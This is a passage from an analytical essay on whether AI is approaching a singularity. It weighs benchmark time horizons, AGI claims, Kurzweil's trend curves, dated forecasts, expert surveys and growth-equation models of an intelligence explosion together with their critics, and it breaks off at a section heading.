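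METR's original tasks could measure time horizons only up to about 16 hours. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that higher measurements were unreliable. To estimate a horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the data about as well as one of 60. Calibrating longer tasks is also expensive because it requires paying several experts to spend days or weeks on each.

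In November, METR extended its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

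### Ordinary work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark automatically, and companies train their models heavily on similar tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons therefore greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. His best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these figures, the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI was under four hours, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR had measured months earlier for a different company's model.

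The two figures measure different things. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its researchers may give agents unusually awkward tasks or describe them badly. But a gap of at least fourfold is hard to dismiss, and a tidy benchmark would probably produce a gap in this direction.

Independent tests of AI systems at real workplaces are still rare. Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is a demanding test from one small organisation, but unlike most benchmarks, it compares the models with what an employer would accept.

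Ability is also uneven within technical work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These scores can rank the models but may not show how far apart they are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none.

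An average score can hide inconsistency too. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that, in a test of financial and data analysis, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about this result (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). Someone who has to check every answer because one in eleven is wrong may save little time.

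Physical work has fewer tests, and they are narrower. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The article gives no figure for human workers, who would probably make far fewer than one mistake in 25. None of these tests covers a job that lasts for months and requires remembering earlier decisions, dealing with colleagues and noticing when the goal has changed.

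### Has human-level AI arrived?

In early 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI has achieved general intelligence. As Johnson explains in an article for the university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across many fields and real competence within them. It does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either, and it does not require thinking like a human, because that is only one way to be intelligent.

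They then apply progressively harder tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They think leading language models pass both. A third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, would exclude almost every person as well. They answer the objection that AI has no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had decades of ordinary physical experience before his illness took away most of his movement, which weakens the comparison.

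In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the argument confuses benchmark scores with flexibility in unfamiliar situations. They cite medical models that still answered correctly when researchers removed essential information from the question, which suggests that the models were exploiting patterns in the test. In another experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but only the people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting.

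Some of their other claims have not held up well. They wrote that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and they played down AI's mathematical results partly because some of the Erdős problems it had solved were obscure. METR's later measurements count against the first claim, at least for software. The cycle double cover conjecture is famous, so if that proof is correct, the objection about obscurity no longer applies to AI's best results. Their economic evidence includes studies from 2023, which can't show what the systems of 2026 can do. Their point that models depend on people to set and evaluate tasks has held up much better, since METR and OpenAI both still find this.

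Other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticises functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does, which underlies the *Nature* argument. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers know language models work by predicting the next token, so their behaviour can be explained without intelligence. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. This standard is impossible to meet, since people would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that a network predicts tokens also explains very little about how it finds a proof.

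LeCun has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text alone doesn't teach them how the physical world works. He wants systems that learn from video to predict the effects of actions. In 2022, for example, he said that no future GPT would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. He also argued that errors build up. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about one in 22,000 when e is 0.1% and n is 10,000. Models now regularly complete tasks involving more text than this, partly because they correct mistakes that the formula treats as permanent. His argument is still much stronger for robots, since nobody has shown one with anything close to a person's range of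 physical skills.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when Astra launched, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI despite the model's nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize launched that benchmark, it said that saturating it would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games are short and have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of what people do.

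Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Chen and colleagues ask whether AI is as general as an individual person, and their case is reasonable if strength in some fields can make up for weakness in others. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, AI that can't learn even one ordinary skill that people learn isn't AGI, and designing a useful test for METR may currently be such a skill.

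## Trend curves, dated predictions and expert surveys

Tests that compare machines with people measure what machines can do on a particular date. Predicting a singularity also requires estimating how quickly machines' abilities will grow. Forecasters have mostly done this by extending past trends or surveying experts.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil drew the best-known curves. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage takes less time than the last. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, for example. He also argued that each technology eventually reaches its limits, but that by then people have found a replacement, as when the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, so overall progress keeps speeding up.

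Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the first gives 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 14,800. Both totals are meaningless without a way to measure a year's worth of progress, and his two main charts use very different measures.

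The first chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, for about 50 machines from 1900 onwards. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curve upwards. By his reckoning, the doubling time fell from three years early in the century to two in the middle and one by the end. The trend runs through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so it began long before Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

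The second chart covers milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the gap between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line because the gaps shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining before the present. If each gap is half the remaining time, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many fit in before today. Unlike exponential growth, the rate of milestones in this pattern becomes infinite on a particular date, which is the kind of singularity Kurzweil says he does not expect. A computing trend that held perfectly would therefore not confirm the milestone chart.

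### Computing since 2001

In the same essay, Kurzweil predicted that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for $1,600, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second. That is about 2 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, a hundredth of what he predicted.

Computing kept getting cheaper, but the amount a dollar buys did not keep doubling every year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Genewein and colleagues estimate faster growth, at 1.5-fold a year. Over 20 years, annual doubling multiplies the amount by about a million, 1.5-fold annual growth by about 3,300, and doubling every two and a half years by 256.

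AI companies have increased training computation faster than chips have improved by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If chips improved 1.5-fold a year, larger budgets and longer training accounted for about threefold growth a year. No company could afford to triple its budget every year for long, since the budget would grow 59,000-fold in a decade.

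### Knees and S-curves

Kurzweil has often written that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve, where slow growth turns into an explosion. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential curve has no knee. A chart of a quantity that doubles every year for ten years looks flat until about year seven and then shoots up. If the doubling continues and the chart covers twenty years, the value at year ten is about a thousandth of the full height, and the apparent knee moves to about year seventeen.

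Kurzweil can reply that some thresholds don't depend on how anyone draws the chart. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. This threshold is definite, but it assumes that calculations per second measure intelligence.

Modis's main objection is that growth in nature and technology usually follows an S-curve, which starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then levels off. A simple S-curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of L is

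y = L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

where t is the time in years. The table compares two such curves with an exponential that doubles every year:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

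Someone with five years of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve the data followed, even though the curves eventually differ by a factor of a thousand.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a series of them to add up to continued exponential growth. Modis thinks the series itself will level off. The computing data can't settle this, since they fit either a temporary slowdown between technologies or the start of a general slowdown. Modis's objection is much stronger against endless acceleration than against machines exceeding people, because an S-curve could level off at a hundred times human ability.

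Newer trend curves have the same weakness. Shivam cites METR's finding that AI's time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, or one doubling every three months. He also reports that 444 days passed between Anthropic's releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, then 186 days before its next leading model and 73 before the one after. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the last. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the following seven weeks. Instead, the gaps averaged about 60 days in 2026. Release gaps are also a poor measure of generation time, because companies decide when to give an update a new name.

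### Choosing the milestones

Myers, the biologist who criticised Kurzweil's argument from the genome, objected in 2009 that many early milestones on the second chart were arbitrary. A biologist could add the first jaws or the first flowers, which would shorten the gaps in the distant past and weaken the impression of acceleration.

The writer Kevin Kelly had found a more basic problem in 2006. Because the chart measures time backwards from the present, it will seem to show a singularity at whatever date someone draws it. People tend to list recent events in much finer detail than ancient ones. Someone in 1900 who listed a few great events from the past decade, a few from the past century and a few from the past thousand years would get nearly the same line, pointing at 1900. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has noticed an apparent convergence of historical events himself, also warned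 that it may come from the way people remember the past.

Logarithmic scales also make large errors look small. On an axis that spans ten orders of magnitude, a date that is wrong by a factor of three moves a point by only about 5% of the axis's length.

To answer the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted milestones from 15 lists by other people and organisations, including Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. These also fell roughly on a straight line. This is a good answer to that charge but not to Kelly's objection, because everyone who made the lists was also looking back from the late twentieth century and probably knew that period best.

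In a 2021 article, Modis tried to test the trend against recent events. He wrote that it implied five milestones in the previous 20 years as important as the internet, the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor or nuclear energy, and that he could find none. This is only weak evidence against the trend, because an invention's importance often takes decades to become clear, and others might have counted deep learning or gene editing. But if choosing milestones is too subjective to refute Kurzweil's chart, then the chart is not good evidence either.

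### Economic growth

The economist Robert Gordon found that productivity growth in the United States had slowed rather than accelerated. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimated the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that does not come from extra labour and equipment. It averaged 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. It rose to 1.03% in the following decade, when businesses adopted the internet, then fell to 0.40% from 2004 to 2014. Productivity doubles in about 37 years at the first rate and about 174 years at the last.

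Defenders of accelerating change reply that economic statistics miss much of the value of free services such as online search, and that factories took decades to make good use of electricity. Both points have some merit. But computing per dollar improved thousands of times over while productivity growth slowed, so exponential progress in computing does not guarantee similar progress elsewhere.

The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold and then 60-fold. A third speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier transitions are very weak evidence for a third, but they show that a century of slow growth would not rule one out.

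Clark told the International Monetary Fund in a lecture that, in one of Anthropic's internal models, US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now (Report, *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers*, 2026). This forecast should be easy to check. It requires growth of about 10% a year. Even if inflation accounted for two or three points of that, the remaining growth would be faster than any the United States has sustained since the Second World War. Clark said the figure "sounds very outlandish" and depends on AI continuing to improve.

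### Dated predictions

Forecasters who give dates allow others to check them. The table leaves out Moravec's dates, which mainly concerned hardware.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Made in | Due | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 1965 | 2000 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | Machines able to do any work a person can do | 1965 | 1985 | Missed |
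| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with AI ahead of people in some fields |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2005 | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |
| Altman | AI that produces new scientific insights | 2025 | 2026 | Apparently correct, at least in mathematics |
| Altman | Robots that do physical tasks in the real world | 2025 | 2027 | Open |

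Kurzweil repeated both dates in 2024. He also has a public $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a strict Turing test by 2029. The test requires three judges to each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. In a 2025 experiment, judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human, but the conversations lasted only five minutes, so the result would not have won him the bet.

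The early misses suggest that confident experts can be badly mistaken about dates, though they do not show that later forecasts are wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions about AI. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A date about 20 years away may often mean little more than that the forecaster expects human-level AI within their career, but not soon.

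### The declarations of 2026

The executives who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun meant different things by it:

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January and July | "We have entered the Singularity" | None given |
| Demis Hassabis | May | People are in its foothills | A process that is still approaching |
| Sam Altman | July | "We are now in the singularity" | Kurzweil's accelerating curve |
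| Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | August | It began on 1 January | A break in business trends |
| Jack Clark | October | "The singularity is here" | Vinge's rapid progress driven by AI |

News reports sometimes added a definition that the speaker had not given. ABC News wrote that Altman was claiming AI could now improve itself, but none of the remarks it quoted mentioned self-improvement. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point. That description is close to Kurzweil's view and leaves open whether Good's loop has started.

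Clark was much clearer in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), which prints the lecture. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and quoted Vinge in support. His evidence included proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He accepted that research productivity had been falling for half a century but argued that AI would reverse this. Report instead gives his definition as AI development outpacing human control. Clark apparently does not think that has happened, since TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* says he told the audience that AI remains under human control.

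The Collisons called the term "singularity" "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" but had unusually specific evidence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, and that the typical business that joined Stripe in 2026 earned 50% more than one that joined in 2025 had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which one-person firms increased by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. These figures suggest that AI is making it easier to start a business, but they are very indirect evidence about machine intelligence, and a useful but ordinary technology could produce the same pattern.

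Several researchers disputed Altman's claim in comments that Shivam collected. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, since Altman had recently said AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw just the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from experience after training. He added that people might not notice the crossing, much as someone falling into a large black hole might not. Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman.

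### Surveys

Surveys reach people with less at stake, but the results depend heavily on the question. Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 took part in the survey, published in 2017. Some of them read this argument: if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The researchers asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The answers were:

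- 12% quite likely (a chance above 80%)
- 17% likely (61% to 80%)
- 21% about even (41% to 60%)
- 24% unlikely (21% to 40%)
- 26% quite unlikely (20% or less)

Of the respondents, 29% found the argument likely and 50% found it unlikely, though 74% gave it more than a one-in-five chance. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and in both years slightly over half of respondents considered the chance at least about even. Opinion had hardly changed, despite very rapid progress in AI.

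Researchers have usually been more confident that AI will eventually surpass people than that it will do so quickly. In the 2017 survey, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within thirty years. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about when AI would reach human level. They received 170 answers from 549 invitations, and the typical respondent gave it a 50% chance of happening by some date between 2040 and 2050.

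Forecasts in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to whatever examples the question brought to mind. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date the same question had produced a year before.

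Interviews can reveal reasons that surveys miss. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, and 11 participants mentioned computing power as a possible constraint. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

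These results don't contradict the 2017 survey. It is much easier to accept that self-improvement is possible than that it will multiply progress tenfold within five years. Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, without requiring a particular speed. Their sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since 157 of the 182 researchers they invited did not take part. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven others had written about AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions.

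Several participants thought workplace culture shaped opinion on both sides. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that people risked looking like crackpots if they raised the subject at a university. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies have to impress investors. Researchers inside the companies said they had seen confident objections fail every couple of years. That experience is relevant, but others can't easily check it.

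In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts, including AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and the AI specialists 24.6%.

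The institute now also runs a regular panel of more than 300 experts. In its first rounds in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, by 2040. Clark's list in October 2026 included a proposed solution to one of them. If mathematicians confirm it, the panel will have been much too cautious again.

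This record is a good reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than such panels predict. It is a weaker reason to expect AGI or a singularity before the dates they give, because AI has improved much faster on tests with clear answers than in ordinary work.

### Do the motives matter?

Some critics explain belief in the singularity by what it offers believers. The philosopher John Gray compares it to apocalyptic myths in which a great event interrupts history, and the astrophysicist Adam Becker sees in it a promise of salvation through technology, including an escape from death. The resemblance is strongest in Kurzweil's work, since he hopes to live long enough to benefit. If such hopes drove forecasts in general, people would tend to predict human-level AI just before the end of their own lives, but Armstrong and Sotala did not find this pattern in their collection of predictions.

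Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, objects to treating the singularity as inevitable because he worries that this leads people to ignore human choices. He wrote, "I do not think the technology is creating itself." This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's law, which can make progress sound automatic. It applies less to Good's argument, which is conditional, and to Chalmers, who explicitly allows for people deciding to stop.

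Commercial interest is easier to document. The Indian Express mentions OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing, and TVN24 reports that Anthropic was expected to list in November at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars. Stripe sent its letter as it confirmed it was buying the AI company OpenRouter. According to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, 88% of the companies on a Forbes list of leading AI firms use Stripe's products. Marcus argues that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job.

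But people with a motive to believe something can still be right. Companies may say that AI is about to transform the world, and invest in it, because they believe it. Some insiders have also argued against their employers' apparent interests. Shivam reports that more than 1,100 researchers, many at the leading AI companies, asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research begins to compound too quickly.

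A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Outsiders can check the price of a graphics card but not the internal model behind Anthropic's $44 trillion forecast, so the company's interest in a high number is a good reason to give that forecast less weight.

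## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion and their critics

Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion start from a cause, AI helping to improve AI, and derive what kind of growth would follow, whereas extrapolating a trend does not require explaining what drives it. The models' results depend mainly on whether better AI speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down.

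### From proportionality to an equation

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the simplest assumption about the loop in which machines design better machines. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers and therefore 10% better at designing machines, its successor should improve on it by about 10% too. Intelligence would then pass a thousand times its starting level in the 73rd generation (1.1⁷³ ≈ 1,051). The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes.

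Bostrom brought in time with a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Suppose AI does all the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to the AI's ability, A. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to A and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to A, the two increases cancel out and A grows by the same amount every year.

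Economists cover these cases and the ones in between with a single equation:

rate of progress = k × Aʳ

Here k sets the overall pace and r describes how strongly progress so far affects further progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Type of growth | First five doublings, in months | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
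|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | Hyperbolic | 12, 10, 8.5, 7.1, 6 | 5.2 years |

In the hyperbolic case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 6.3 years. On a chart, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at that point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers usually assume that the equation stops being accurate some time before the asymptote, possibly after an enormous amount of growth.

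To find out what r might be, several researchers have borrowed an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The parameter λ describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the percentage growth when technology is twice as advanced.

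Human researchers do not multiply whenever technology improves, but AI researchers could. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it can do with a given amount of computing. A fixed stock of computing, C, then supplies research labour of L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation multiplies A^λ by A^(1−β), so

r = 1 + λ − β

and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Take λ = 0.75. If β is 0.5, r is 1.25 and efficiency grows a thousandfold in about five years on the table's assumptions. If β is 1.25, r is 0.5 and the same growth takes 75 years, even though AI does all the research in both cases. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for a runaway.

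On this definition, growth in A means more AI labour, but not necessarily more intelligent AI. Ord calls it a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he notes that nobody has yet modelled that possibility properly.

### The burden of proof

The most thorough recent criticism is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in which the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may come close to human intelligence and disputes only the assumptions about growth. The first of his five reasons for doubt is that advocates make an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. They often describe machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and in one of Bostrom's models intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite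 at 18.

He particularly doubts that fast growth would last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to historical world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. But population growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, reply by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for AI safety and has much better arguments behind it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable in its abstract, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety. This reply is reasonable, since a tenfold gain needs less evidence than a thousandfold one. But it gives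 up some of what Good and Bostrom claimed, and evidence for the weak version shouldn't count as evidence for theirs.

Thorstad also questions the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing helped invent the computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves.

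Both criticisms seem right. A defender of the thesis would need data on many successive improvements, which economists have tried to supply.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's second reason is that research gets harder as a field advances. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more people and money into research.

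Thorstad expects AI researchers to run into the same problem, because the research is difficult no matter who does it. He is right, but the growth equation already includes this difficulty as β. A runaway depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to offset it.

In Bloom and colleagues' figures, progress in chips stayed roughly steady while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21.5 doublings in total. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, which makes λ about five times β. With λ at 1, β is about 0.2 and r is about 1.8. If better chips had supplied the research labour in proportion to their capacity, the equation would have produced hyperbolic growth despite the fall in productivity.

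The same calculation bears on an argument by Bostrom. According to *Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom thought roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad points out that the effort had in fact grown enormously. Constant effort would imply a β of zero and an r of 2, so the correction lowers r for chips from 2 to about 1.8, still well above the threshold.

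Other fields look very different. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a β of about 3 when λ is 1, so r is about −1. Growth would have slowed even if every improvement in productivity had brought a proportional increase in researchers.

AI software could resemble either case. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the same test to it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing needed to run an image classifier at a fixed standard fell by a factor of 18, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. After allowing for other improvements, such as better prompting, Eth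 and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubled about every six months. If research effort doubled every year, each doubling of effort would have brought two doublings of efficiency, and λ would be twice β. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

This is the best available reply to Thorstad's second reason, but it depends on what counts as research effort. AI companies have also given their researchers far more computing for experiments. The computing used to train leading models has doubled every five or six months. If computing for experiments has grown about as fast and contributed much of the progress, total research effort may have grown as quickly as software efficiency, and r could be close to or below 1.

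*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes further problems with the data. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give a substantial chance that returns are above the threshold, but their ranges also include values below it. Researchers who measure effort by counting papers in one field miss ideas from other fields, and those who count only a company's staff miss what it learned from universities.

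### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks, like the wait for prototypes that held back the copied engineer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a research project s-fold and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

With s = 10 the project goes 5.3 times as fast, and with s = 100 it goes 9.2 times as fast. No increase in s can take it past ten times its original speed. An explosion would require AI to speed up nearly everything, including mining, building factories and generating electricity if the loop relies on new hardware.

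This argument is strong against infinite growth but much weaker against a large acceleration. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up alone would bring a decade of progress every year. The remaining tenth is not fixed either, because researchers tend to work on whatever is slowing them down and may find ways to do with less of it.

A software-only feedback loop does not depend on building factories, but Eth and Davidson identify two other obstacles. A fixed amount of computing limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and training each new generation of AI may take months. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so both obstacles might shrink as the software improves.

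### Can researchers replace computing?

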